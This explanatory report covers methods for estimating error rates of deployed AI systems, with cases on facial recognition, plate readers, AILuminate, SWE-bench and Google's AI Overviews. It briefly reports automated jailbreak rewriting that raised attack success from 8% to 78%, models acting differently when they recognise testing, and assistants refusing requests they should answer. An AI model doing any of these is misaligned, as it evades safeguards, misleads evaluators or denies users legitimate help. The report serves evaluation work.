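# Measuring the error rates of deployed AI systems: benchmarks, internal review and sampled human audits

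## What the error rate of a deployed AI system is, and three ways to estimate it

The error rate of a deployed AI system is the share of its outputs in real use that are wrong by a stated definition. A system is deployed if people already rely on it, such as a chatbot that answers customers or a camera network that compares passing faces with a police watchlist. Operators rarely know the true rate, because checking every output would usually cost more than the system saves, and for some outputs nobody can establish the right answer. They therefore check a smaller set of outputs and estimate the overall rate from it.

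The example throughout is an invented assistant that gives 10 million answers a month. Nine million are answers to routine questions, and 1% of those are wrong. The other million are answers to hard questions, and 11% of those are wrong. That makes 90,000 wrong answers to routine questions and 110,000 to hard ones, or 200,000 in all, an error rate of 2%. A real operator would not have these numbers, but fixing them here makes it possible to compare each estimate with the true error rate.

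If the error rate stays at 2% and traffic doubles, the number of wrong answers also doubles, to 400,000 a month. Mistakes in the estimate grow with traffic too. Even at the original traffic, an operator whose estimate is off by one percentage point overstates or understates the number of wrong answers by 100,000 a month. Some systems handle far more traffic. Flock Safety, a US company whose roadside cameras read licence plates for police forces, processes about 20 billion vehicle scans a month, according to Sims in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*. At that volume, a difference of 0.01 percentage points in the error rate is 2 million scans a month.

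### The three methods

A standardised failure benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with fixed scoring rules, built to measure how often a system fails on them. It scores outputs that the system produces for the test, in reply to questions no user sent. The benchmark's designers decide what counts as wrong, mostly in advance, by attaching a correct answer or a marking scheme to each question. For the assistant, this might mean 2,000 questions with known answers, which the operator can run overnight and repeat on the next version. How well the error rate on those questions estimates the rate on the 10 million real ones depends on how closely the test resembles what users ask.

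The internal review rate is the share of outputs that an organisation's own reviewers, users or appeal channels correct, override or report. It covers real outputs, but only those that somebody had a reason to look at, for example because a customer complained or an employee disagreed with a recommendation. Staff and users decide what is wrong while doing something else, often by unwritten standards. The method takes little extra work because the records already exist, but it misses errors that nobody reports. If users report one wrong answer in twenty, the assistant's 200,000 errors produce 10,000 reports and an internal review rate of 0.1%. From that rate alone, an operator cannot tell whether the system makes few errors or users report few of them.

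In a sampled human audit, trained auditors check a random sample of outputs from real use and decide which are wrong by a written rule. The operator draws the sample from a list or log of outputs, called the sampling frame; for the assistant, this is the log of the month's 10 million answers. Because the operator knows each answer's chance of being sampled, it can estimate the error rate for the whole log with simple arithmetic. An audit costs far more per answer than a benchmark run, and auditors make mistakes and disagree with one another.

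### Bias, random error and the mistakes of the checker

An estimate can be wrong because of random error or bias, and a larger sample reduces only random error. Random error comes from chance in which answers are drawn. A random sample of 1,000 of the assistant's answers will contain 20 wrong ones on average, but one sample may contain 14 and the next 27. Bias comes from a fault in the method and remains however often the measurement is repeated. An auditor who samples only answers to hard questions will find about 110 wrong in 1,000 and about 11,000 wrong in 100,000. Both samples give an error rate of about 11%, but the assistant's overall rate is 2%.

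A confidence interval is a range that expresses the random error, usually at the 95% level. If one drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. For 20 wrong answers in 1,000, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, or roughly 130,000 to 307,000 wrong answers a month. The calculation does not account for bias. The auditor with her 100,000 hard questions gets a narrow interval, 10.8% to 11.2%, that is far from the true 2%.

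The checker, human or machine, may also misjudge answers. Two numbers describe a checker's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the checker marks as wrong, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that the checker marks as correct. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% checks a random 10,000 of the assistant's answers, of which 200 are wrong and 9,800 correct. On average, she catches 160 of the wrong answers and also marks 2% of the correct ones, or 196, as wrong. She therefore marks 356 answers as wrong and reports an error rate of 3.56% when the true rate is 2%. More than half of the answers she marked as wrong were correct, because there are 49 correct answers for every wrong one and even a small rate of mistakes on them adds many false errors. The rarer the real errors are, the larger this overestimate becomes relative to the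 true rate.

### The written rule

Someone has to write down what counts as an error before anyone can calculate an error rate. The answer is usually not obvious, but people often skip this step because they think it is.

Police licence-plate readers show why it is difficult to define an error. Software reads the plates of passing cars from camera images and raises an alert when one matches a "hotlist" of, for example, stolen vehicles. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that an audit in Los Angeles found police had improperly "investigated" 161 people in two months after such alerts. Sims names outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions as a primary cause. In those cases the software may have read the plate correctly, but the car was no longer stolen or never had been. Such an alert is an error if we count every alert that points officers at a car they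 had no reason to stop, but not if we count only misread plates. Both definitions are defensible, because an engineer improving the camera needs to know how often plates are misread, while a driver who is pulled over cares only whether there was a reason for the stop.

The assistant's operator must likewise decide whether an answer is wrong if it was true last year but no longer is, if it leaves out a warning the user needed, or if it is right but cites a reference that does not exist. The operator must also decide whether to count refusals. Suppose the assistant declines 3% of all requests when it should have answered them, and the 2% error rate excludes those refusals. Counting them as errors raises the rate to 5% without any change to the system. Two teams using different rules can therefore correctly report 2% and 5% for the same product.

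### The unit

The rule also has to specify whether to count claims, answers, conversations or users. The assistant's 2% is a rate per answer. Suppose each conversation has ten answers. If errors are independent, meaning that one wrong answer doesn't change the chance that the next is wrong, a conversation has no errors with probability 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817. So 18.3% of conversations contain at least one wrong answer, or about 183,000 in a month with a million conversations.

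Errors are seldom independent, though. When they cluster, the same 200,000 wrong answers fall into fewer conversations. Errors cluster partly because some questions are harder than others. If each user asks either ten routine questions or ten hard ones, then 9.6% of the routine conversations contain an error (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 68.8% of the hard ones do (1 − 0.89¹⁰), for an average of 15.5% across all conversations. Errors can also cluster when the assistant misunderstands the user early on and builds on the misunderstanding. If a conversation that goes wrong contains four wrong answers on average, only 50,000 conversations, or 5%, go wrong, although the rate per answer is still 2%.

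Flock's cameras produced a real cluster of errors in Roseville, California, where police use them. The system flagged one man's car as stolen or tied to a felony at least six times because it misread a 9 on his plate as an 8, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026). This cluster counts as at least six errors if the unit is the alert, but only one if it is the driver.

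Error rates are lower when they are counted over smaller units. If each of the assistant's answers makes five separate factual claims, and one wrong claim makes the whole answer wrong, then about 0.4% of claims are wrong, assuming errors are independent. Flock also uses a small unit for its accuracy figure. Davis Vanguard reports the company's claim that, under optimal conditions, its cameras correctly read more than 96% of licence-plate characters. If each character is right 96% of the time and mistakes are independent, a seven-character plate is entirely right about 75% of the time. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since a blurred photograph spoils several characters at once, so the real share of fully correct plates should be higher. *Rules Of The Road*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, restates Flock's claim as reading "license plates with 96% accuracy", which is a stronger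 claim because it applies to whole plates.

The sensible unit for measuring an error rate is the one in which an error does harm. That unit is a single answer when someone looks up one fact, but a whole conversation when someone uses ten answers to fill in a tax form, because an error in any of them spoils the form.

### The denominator

An error rate is a fraction, and its denominator can matter more than its numerator. The assistant's 110,000 wrong answers to hard questions are 11% of its answers to hard questions, 1.1% of all its answers and 55% of all its errors.

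The choice of denominator is most likely to mislead with detectors, systems that search a large number of cases for a few that matter. If a detector checks 1,000,000 cases and raises 100 alerts, 60 of them wrong, its false-alert rate is 0.006% when measured against all cases and 60% when measured against alerts. Both figures are correct, so someone could make the detector look good or bad by quoting only one.

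The false-alert rate of live facial recognition depends on whether it is calculated per face scanned or per alert. The police put up a camera in a public place, software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers nearby receive an alert when it finds a likely match. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a press release from London's Metropolitan Police, gives a false-alert rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, or ten people out of more than three million faces scanned. POST, the British Parliament's research office for science and technology, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were true, which means 0.48% were false. That rate is still low, but it is roughly 1,500 times the one in the press release.

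So far the system has looked very good or better whichever denominator is used, but at London's railway stations the choice of denominator completely changes the result. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces there and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), in which the campaign group Big Brother Watch relays a report from the newspaper Metro. The observed error rate was 0.0003% per face, the same as the Metropolitan Police's figure, but 100% per alert, although a rate based on a single alert has an enormous random error. During the Metropolitan Police's pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, which raised one false alert, and officers made 173 arrests, according to *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition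 pilot*. The error rate per face was almost the same in Croydon as at the stations.

The difference between them comes from the number of correct alerts, which depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past and how many of those the system recognises. The station counts don't show whether nobody on the list came by or the cameras missed those who did. A passer-by who wants to know how likely the camera is to flag her by mistake should look at the rate per face, while an officer deciding how much to trust an alert needs the rate per alert.

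Comparing error rates between groups of people also requires the number of people scanned in each group. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten errors are few, but to judge the force's claim we would also need to know how many of the three million faces scanned belonged to black people.

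The press reported a much worse number for Roseville's plate readers, for the same structural reason. The Roseville Police Department counted 1,011 misreads among 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, or 71%. Jalopnik ran a headline that put the cameras' accuracy at 29%, which readers will take to mean that they misread most plates. Forrester compares the 71% directly with Flock's 96%, although the first is a share of alerts and the second a share of characters. Nobody has published the share of all plates that the Roseville cameras misread. Flock blames the city's set-up, with older cameras mounted high and far from the cars. That may well be right, but the 71% neither supports nor weakens that explanation unless we know how many plates the cameras read.

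The number of vehicles scanned was probably very large. *Placer County CA SO*, Flock Safety's public page for the sheriff's office in Roseville's county, listed 913,642 vehicles detected and 1,013 hotlist hits in 30 days, or about one hit for every 900 vehicles. If 71% of those hits were misreads (an assumption, since that figure comes from a different agency), false alerts would come to 0.08% of vehicles. That would understate the misread rate, because misread plates that match nothing on the hotlist trigger no alert and go unnoticed.

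### Severity levels

A single error rate counts a misspelt street name and a dangerous drug dose equally, so an operator who publishes only that rate could halve it by fixing spelling. The usual remedy is a scale of severity levels, written down with the rule. The assistant's operator might use four: slips that mislead nobody, errors that waste a user's time, errors that lose someone money or a legal right, and errors that endanger someone. Auditors decide whether an answer is wrong and then assign a level, and the operator reports a rate for each level. With an overall error rate of 2%, if one wrong answer in a hundred belongs to the top level, that is 2,000 a month, or 0.02% of all answers.

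Whoever designs the scale has to state whether it grades the harm that an error could do or the harm that it did. The police figures measure the harm done. The Metropolitan Police reported that, of the ten people whom London's cameras falsely flagged, officers did not stop four, spoke to the other six for under five minutes, and arrested none. In Roseville, none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because dispatchers and officers have to compare the plate with the hotlist before they act. That is a good record for the cameras and the checks together, but it would be a poor guide to the harm the same cameras would do in a town that skipped the checks, which Sims notes California does not require. Grading by potential harm avoids this problem but requires auditors to imagine consequences.

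### What practitioners say is missing

An operator can choose the rule, unit, denominator and severity scale without collecting data. Reference labels are harder to get, and every method needs them. A reference label is a verdict of "right" or "wrong" on a checked output, which is treated as the truth for the measurement. Engineers call a collection of these labels "ground truth".

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of what people who monitor AI systems lack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in the spring of 2025, the largest with 157 participants from industry, universities and elsewhere. The researchers worked from notes and quote participants anonymously. The report organises complaints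 well but does not show what share of operators has each problem.

Missing reference labels are a prominent complaint. After deployment, labels are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to research quoted by Rao and colleagues, and without them evaluators often have no reliable way to decide whether a language model's output is correct. People can produce the labels, but reviewers struggle to keep up when a system gains users quickly, and participants pointed to the cost of human review. One participant also doubted that surveying users would work, expecting people to ignore automatic pop-up surveys or only unhappy users to respond.

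Participants also lacked agreed standards. Several said it was unclear what to monitor and how, and they wanted baselines and thresholds for when a change in performance should trigger a review. One participant called measuring uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Measuring it matters more for AI systems than for most software because the same system can respond differently to the same request, so a single test run shows only one of several possible results. How to divide the work between automated monitoring and human checks remained an open question.

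When some of a system's outputs have not been confirmed as right or wrong, its error rate is best reported as a range. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) makes this possible by listing confirmed and unconfirmed true alerts in separate columns. On 12 December 2025 the system raised 15 alerts in Manchester city centre, of which the force lists 13 as confirmed true and 2 as unconfirmed true. The error rate per alert that day was zero if both unconfirmed alerts were right and 13% if both were wrong.

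The assistant's operator can do the same. If auditors find 2% of answers wrong and can't decide about another 1%, the error rate is between 2% and 3%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving the undecided answers out of the count could hide up to 100,000 errors a month.

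## Estimating the error rate from a standardised failure benchmark

Practitioners complain of a shortage of reference labels. A benchmark avoids this problem because its builders choose questions whose answers they already know. However, it measures the system's error rate on those questions rather than on the ones users ask.

### Building, running and scoring the test

The assistant's operator first chooses the items, each a question with a key for marking the output. It could take them from a public set, pay experts to write them, or adapt them from its own log after removing personal details. Suppose it assembles 2,000 items, half routine and half hard, because its engineers expect most errors on the hard ones. Somebody other than the writer should answer every item before the test is used, since a correct output will be marked as an error if the key is wrong.

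The operator then runs the system as deployed, with the same model version, hidden instructions, search tools and filters that users get. Leaving one out can change the result. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a table of safety grades from an industry consortium, the language model Ministral 8B gets "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter on its outputs. A filter also raises the grade of Mistral Large, a bigger model, by one level.

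Software can score an output that is a number or a name by comparing it with the answer key. Free text has to be scored by people or by an AI judge (a language model that marks another system's outputs), and both make mistakes.

The error rate is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of items. If the assistant gets 120 of the 2,000 items wrong, its error rate is 6%, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 5.0% to 7.1%. Because a language model's answers vary, it is worth running each item several times. Ten runs of 2,000 items give less information than one run of 20,000 different items, because the ten answers to one item tend to be right or wrong together. The operator should average the ten results for each item and compute the interval from the 2,000 averages.

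Written standards for benchmark evaluations are new. NIST released a first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for public comment until the end of March 2026.

### What an AILuminate grade leaves out

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark follows these steps on a larger scale for a narrow kind of error. It tests how a chatbot responds when a malicious or vulnerable user asks for something dangerous. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, companies under contract wrote the prompts, and there are 12,000 public ones for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language.

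A group of language models marks each response as violating the rules or not. MLCommons trained some of these models on responses that three people had each marked, with the majority verdict as the reference label. It keeps the make-up of the group secret because a developer who had the models could use them to filter its own chatbot's responses and get a perfect score from a system that was not perfectly safe.

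The score S is the percentage of responses that violate the rules. Four of the five grades depend on S*, which is S divided by a reference score. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights and uses the worse of their two scores. An S* of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". The fifth grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold of 0.1% of responses.

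A buyer therefore can't tell from the grade alone how often a chatbot fails. If the reference violates the rules in 2% of its responses, a "Good" system does so in 1% to 3%. If next year's reference has a rate of 1%, the same grade covers 0.5% to 1.5%, and a system that hasn't changed may drop a grade.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the benchmark's other limits. The prompts are artificial, because privacy and the nature of the requests would make it almost impossible to record real ones from unknowing users. Each test consists of a single prompt and a single response, so the benchmark does not cover conversations that become dangerous only after several messages. It also excludes bias, inaccurate medical advice and expert attackers. The last omission is important. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which software rewrote prompts to get past a model's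 defences, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that several leading models had "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings in standard use, but that safety fell in every model tested with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards.

The makers also list three sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, variation in the system's responses, and mistakes by the evaluator. They consider the evaluator's mistakes the largest source, and acknowledge that the resulting error band can span more than one grade. They tuned the evaluator to rarely miss a violating response, so it flags many harmless ones. They think this has a limited effect on the grades, because the reference's score includes the same excess of false positives.

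Comparing a system with a reference only partly cancels the evaluator's errors. In an invented example, suppose 1% of the system's responses and 2% of the reference's violate the rules. The ratio is 0.5, which should be graded "Very Good". If the evaluator catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses, the measured rates will be 3.9% for the system and 4.8% for the reference. The ratio rises to 0.81, and the grade drops to "Good". False flags add about the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1 and makes the systems look more alike than they are.

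Some systems have no grade. For the French version, MLCommons lists three that met its criteria but are missing from the results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. Those three may not be typical.

AILuminate is still a reasonable test, but an operator whose chatbot violates the rules on 1% of the benchmark's prompts can't conclude that 1% of the chatbot's answers to users violate them too, because most users never ask how to commit a crime.

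### Accuracy on these items, on similar items and in real use

Even an operator who only wants to know how the system does on questions like those in the benchmark has to decide which questions count as similar. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST AI 800-3, 2026) separate two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is performance on the whole population of similar questions that the benchmark's builders might have included. Subtracting either from 100% gives the corresponding error rate.

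The best estimate of both is the same average, but they have different margins of error. Call the number of questions n and the number of runs of each question k. Let B be the variance between questions, which is large if the system finds some much harder than others. Let W be the average variance within a question, which is large if the system is right on one run and wrong on the next. The variance of the estimate is then:

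- for benchmark accuracy, W/(nk)
- for generalised accuracy, B/n + W/(nk)

Suppose the assistant misses the same 120 of the 2,000 questions on every run. W is zero, so its 6% error rate on the benchmark has no random error. Its error rate on similar questions still has an interval of 5.0% to 7.1%, because another 2,000 questions of the same kind might have included 105 or 135 that it can't answer. More runs won't narrow that interval, but more questions will. Now suppose instead that every question has the same 6% chance of a wrong answer on every run. B is zero, and running each question ten times reduces the margin of error for both rates from about 1 percentage point to 0.3.

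Real systems lie between these extremes. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, and NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One task was solving word problems about simple tables, and the other was judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their results varied more from question to question. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore favour new questions for the table task and repeated runs for the logic task.

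The usual shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of n. The resulting interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fit a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. This model gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions about the questions. Some pairs of systems may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions, so a buyer choosing between two products should ask which comparison the vendor has made.

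Neither quantity measures accuracy in real use. The wider population consists of questions similar to those in the benchmark, but users may ask different ones. They also make typing mistakes, ask about last week's news and refer back to earlier messages. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton comment on NIST's draft practices, draws on over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models and notes a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark results and real use.

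### From the benchmark's mix to the real mix

One part of that gap is easy to correct. If the operator knows what share of real questions falls into each stratum, or group, and has an error rate for each, the overall rate is the sum of share times rate:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

Here wᵢ is the share of real use in stratum i, rᵢ is the error rate in that stratum, and the shares add up to 1.

The assistant's benchmark is half routine and half hard questions, so its error rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%. That is three times the true rate of 2%, and an operator who applied it to 10 million monthly answers would report 600,000 errors instead of 200,000. In real use, 90% of questions are routine and 10% are hard, so the reweighted estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. Reweighting also changes the margin of error, which is about 0.6 percentage points (a range of 1.4% to 2.6%) if the benchmark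 found 10 errors in 1,000 routine questions and 110 in 1,000 hard ones. The routine questions produced only 10 of the 120 errors, but they account for almost nine-tenths of the estimate's variance because they have nine times the weight.

The operator has to estimate each group's share of real questions by classifying a random sample from the log with the same rule that sorted the benchmark. If 15% of real questions are hard instead of 10%, the true rate is 2.5%. Some real questions will fit neither group. The sample shows how common they are, but the benchmark provides no error rate for them, and reweighting can't supply it.

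The more serious assumption is that the error rate within each stratum is the same in real use as in the test. Suppose the benchmark's routine items are neatly phrased, but users' routine questions are vague enough that the assistant gets 2% of them wrong instead of 1%. The true overall rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 11% = 2.9%, while the reweighted benchmark still gives 2%. The operator's estimate is 90,000 errors a month too low, and nothing in the benchmark results would reveal this. The same one-point mistake in the hard stratum would make the estimate only 10,000 too low. For an overall error rate, it is therefore more important that the easy questions are realistic, although test builders tend to put their effort into the hard ones.

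### Faulty items and leaked items

The formula also assumes that the scores are correct. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of a benchmark's items, and the assistant's true error rate is 2%. The assistant will be marked wrong on nearly all of the faulty items and 2% of the sound ones, so its measured error rate will be about 4.9%. Faulty items matter more as systems improve. They account for about 60% of the apparent errors in this example, but would account for only about 9% if the true error rate were 30%.

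Some well-known benchmarks have far more faults than that. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, in which a system writes a fix and automated tests decide whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, the 59.4% can't be used to estimate the share of faulty tests among the other 362. But the 82 faulty problems are enough to make the set useless for distinguishing a system that fails on 15% of it from one that fails on 20%.

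The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data. This leakage, also called contamination, lowers the measured error rate because a model can reproduce a memorised answer without working it out. If a third of the assistant's 2,000 items had leaked and it answered all of those correctly, its measured rate would fall from 6% to 4% without any improvement on new questions. Faulty keys raise the measured rate and can offset the effect of leakage, so a plausible result may contain plenty of both.

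Keeping the items secret protects against leakage, and MLCommons does this with half of its prompts. In July 2026, NIST launched a scheme called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Since the developers never receive the data, they can't train on it. NIST (2026) plans for hundreds of tests, including some on sensitive but unclassified government data, but the scheme started with only three tests and results from a single model. The three tests, listed in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, are image analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

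Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from checking it for faulty items. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests are public, but in a closed scheme the data provider and NIST have to find the mistakes themselves. AITE may do more to make tests realistic than to find faulty items, because a hospital or an agency could submit cases from its own work, which come closer to real use than anything a contractor would invent.

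### Google's AI Overviews

A dispute over Google's AI Overviews shows most of these problems. The overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google places above its search results. The New York Times asked the start-up Oumi to measure their accuracy. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 short factual questions with one correct answer each. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports that, across 4,326 searches in each round, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had switched to a newer model, Gemini 3.

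Google rejected the study. Its spokesperson told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the test used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". All three complaints concern bias. Random error is small because, with 4,326 usable answers, the margin of error around the 9% estimate would be less than one percentage point.

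Oumi replies that people checked a small sample of the AI judges' verdicts and that it allowed for the judges' mistakes. It mentions a sample of 25 accurate overviews for the judge that looked for unsupported claims, which is too few to estimate a low error rate precisely.

Because of the faulty answers, Google prefers a corrected version of the benchmark with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi points out that Gemini models score within about 3% on the two versions. That difference matters for an error rate, though Oumi regards it as minor. If three percentage points of the measured 9% came from faulty answers, the true rate would be 6%, a third lower.

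Google's last complaint is the strongest. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA favours questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it is harder than a random collection of factual questions. But every question has a short, undisputed answer, whereas many people ask Google about things that may not, such as a rash or a tax rule. The benchmark could therefore overstate or understate the error rate on real searches, and Google has not settled the matter by publishing its own figure.

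The press then multiplied the error rate by Google's search volume. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. TechSpot applied an error rate of one in ten to all of them, which gave more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. But many searches don't produce an overview. When a search showed none, Oumi's software waited and tried again, and Oumi computed its 91% only from overviews that it could assess. That is a sensible way to measure how accurate overviews are, but it doesn't measure how often people see them.

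Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, measured how often searches return an overview. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 queries from its list of trending searches in the United States, and 13.7% returned one. At that share and a 9% error rate, Google would show about 7 million wrong overviews an hour, an eighth of TechSpot's figure. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or 26 million an hour, the result of assuming that half of all searches return an overview.

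The 7 million figure is also unreliable. Half of the trending queries were about sport, where overviews are rarer than average, and each query counts the same whether a thousand or a million people typed it. Trending searches also leave out obscure questions that few people ask at once. The estimated number of errors depends more on the share of searches with an overview than on anything Oumi measured. Raising that share from 13.7% to 50% multiplies the number of errors by nearly four, while the improvement from the old model to the new one cut it by 40%.

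The study by Xu and colleagues also contains the strata that the reweighting formula needs. Queries phrased as questions returned an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all other queries. But few of the trending queries were questions, so questions account for only 36% of the overviews. SimpleQA consists entirely of questions, so Oumi's 9% is an estimate for roughly a third of the overviews in that sample, and there is no error rate for the rest. If overviews for other queries were wrong 3% of the time (an invented figure), the overall error rate would be about 5%.

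Both teams measured roughly the share of claims in an overview that the cited web pages support, and their results show most clearly how much the test material and the rule matter. Oumi found 67%, while Xu and colleagues found 89%, from 98,020 claims. The teams used different searches and different evidence. Oumi compared each claim with the passages that Google's links point to, and Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages. If the support for a claim is further down the page, the claim counts as unsupported under Oumi's rule but supported under the other. Neither figure is an accuracy rate, since a claim can match its source and still be false.

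### Ontario's AI scribes

In Ontario, Canada, the argument was about a much smaller test. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 of them for doctors to buy. In May 2026 Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published a report criticising how the agency had evaluated them.

Supply Ontario assessed the AI scribes, according to C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI’s Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada’s Commercialization Opportunity*, although many headlines gave the impression that Ontario's auditor had tested them. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the auditor reviewed tests in which all 20 vendors' products transcribed two simulated conversations between a doctor and a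 patient. Every product made at least one error. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026).

Nine of the 20 products, or 45%, invented information, but the rate per note may be lower. If each product wrote one note for each of the two conversations, there were 40 notes. Between 9 and 18 of them contained invented information, depending on how many of the nine products did this in both notes. The rate per note on this test was therefore between 22.5% and 45%.

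The provincial minister replied, correctly, that the errors did not come from clinical use, which is a good reason not to apply the 22.5% or 45% figures to Ontario's medical practices. Doctors also objected to the report, according to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals. The test covered 20 systems but used only two conversations, so it gives some idea of how the products compare on those two and very little of how any of them would do on the next thousand patients. A mumbled drug name in one script could cause errors in a dozen products at once.

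But the reply doesn't show that the products are safe. If each product had a 5% chance of making an error in a note, it would get through both conversations without an error about 90% of the time. Most of the 20 products should therefore have done so, but none did. Either the scripts were much harder than ordinary consultations or the error rate in ordinary consultations is well above 5%. Researchers could find out by comparing a random sample of real notes with recordings of the visits, if patients agree to it. They would also have to specify whether the rate from clinical use counts errors in the draft or only those that remain after the doctor has corrected it.

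The test had little influence in the purchasing process. According to the website AI Directory, the average product scored 12 out of 20 for the accuracy of its notes, and accuracy made up about 4% of the total score. With so little weight on accuracy, a product could do badly on it and still win approval.

### What benchmarks do best

Both disputes began when people read a benchmark result as a rate for real use. Benchmarks are more reliable for comparisons. Oumi asked the same questions in October and February, so errors in the answer key affect the measured change much less than they affect either round's score. Google's overviews did get better at SimpleQA questions between the two rounds, whatever their error rate on ordinary searches. Accuracy also rose when Oumi compared only the questions that had usable overviews in both rounds. The share of unsupported claims rose too, which a single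 correctness score would not have shown.

A benchmark is the only one of the three methods that works before release, when there are no real outputs to review or audit. Supply Ontario was right to test the scribes before doctors bought them, but it could have learned much more by using a few dozen more scripts.

Finally, a benchmark can cover dangerous cases that an ordinary sample is likely to miss. If 0.02% of the assistant's answers endanger someone, a random sample of 1,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing none of them. With a benchmark, the operator can test the assistant on 1,000 questions about drug doses in one night. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of those wrong, and one in 500 logged questions from real users concerns a dose, or 20,000 a month. If the assistant gets the same share of real dose questions wrong, the operator should expect about 2,000 dangerous answers a month.

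## Estimating the error rate from internal review, overrides, appeals and complaints

Once a system is in use, its operator can also count the errors that staff and users catch in its answers to real questions, but it is hard to work out how many they miss.

### How a wrong answer gets into the records

The channels differ in how much has to happen before an error counts.

| Channel | What has to happen first |
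|---|---|
| Staff correction | An employee reads a draft before it goes out, spots the mistake and fixes it, and the software logs the edit as a correction and not as a change of style. |
| Override | An employee disagrees with the system's recommendation, has the authority to decide otherwise and uses it. |
| Escalation | The user or the system hands the case to a person, who looks back at the system's answer and records that it was wrong. |
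| Appeal | The person affected learns of the decision, knows how to contest it and thinks it worth the trouble, and a reviewer reverses it. |
| User report | The user realises that the answer is wrong and tells the operator, and someone confirms it. |
| Reverted work | Someone uses the output, such as a piece of code, runs into a problem, undoes the change and traces the fault to the AI system. |

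Some errors go unreported at every step between a wrong answer and a complaint. Suppose users notice a quarter of the assistant's 200,000 wrong answers, 40% of those who notice look for a way to complain, and half of those finish the form. Then 5% of the errors, or 10,000, reach the operator. A shorter form that everyone finishes would double the number of reports and raise the internal review rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, without any change in the assistant.

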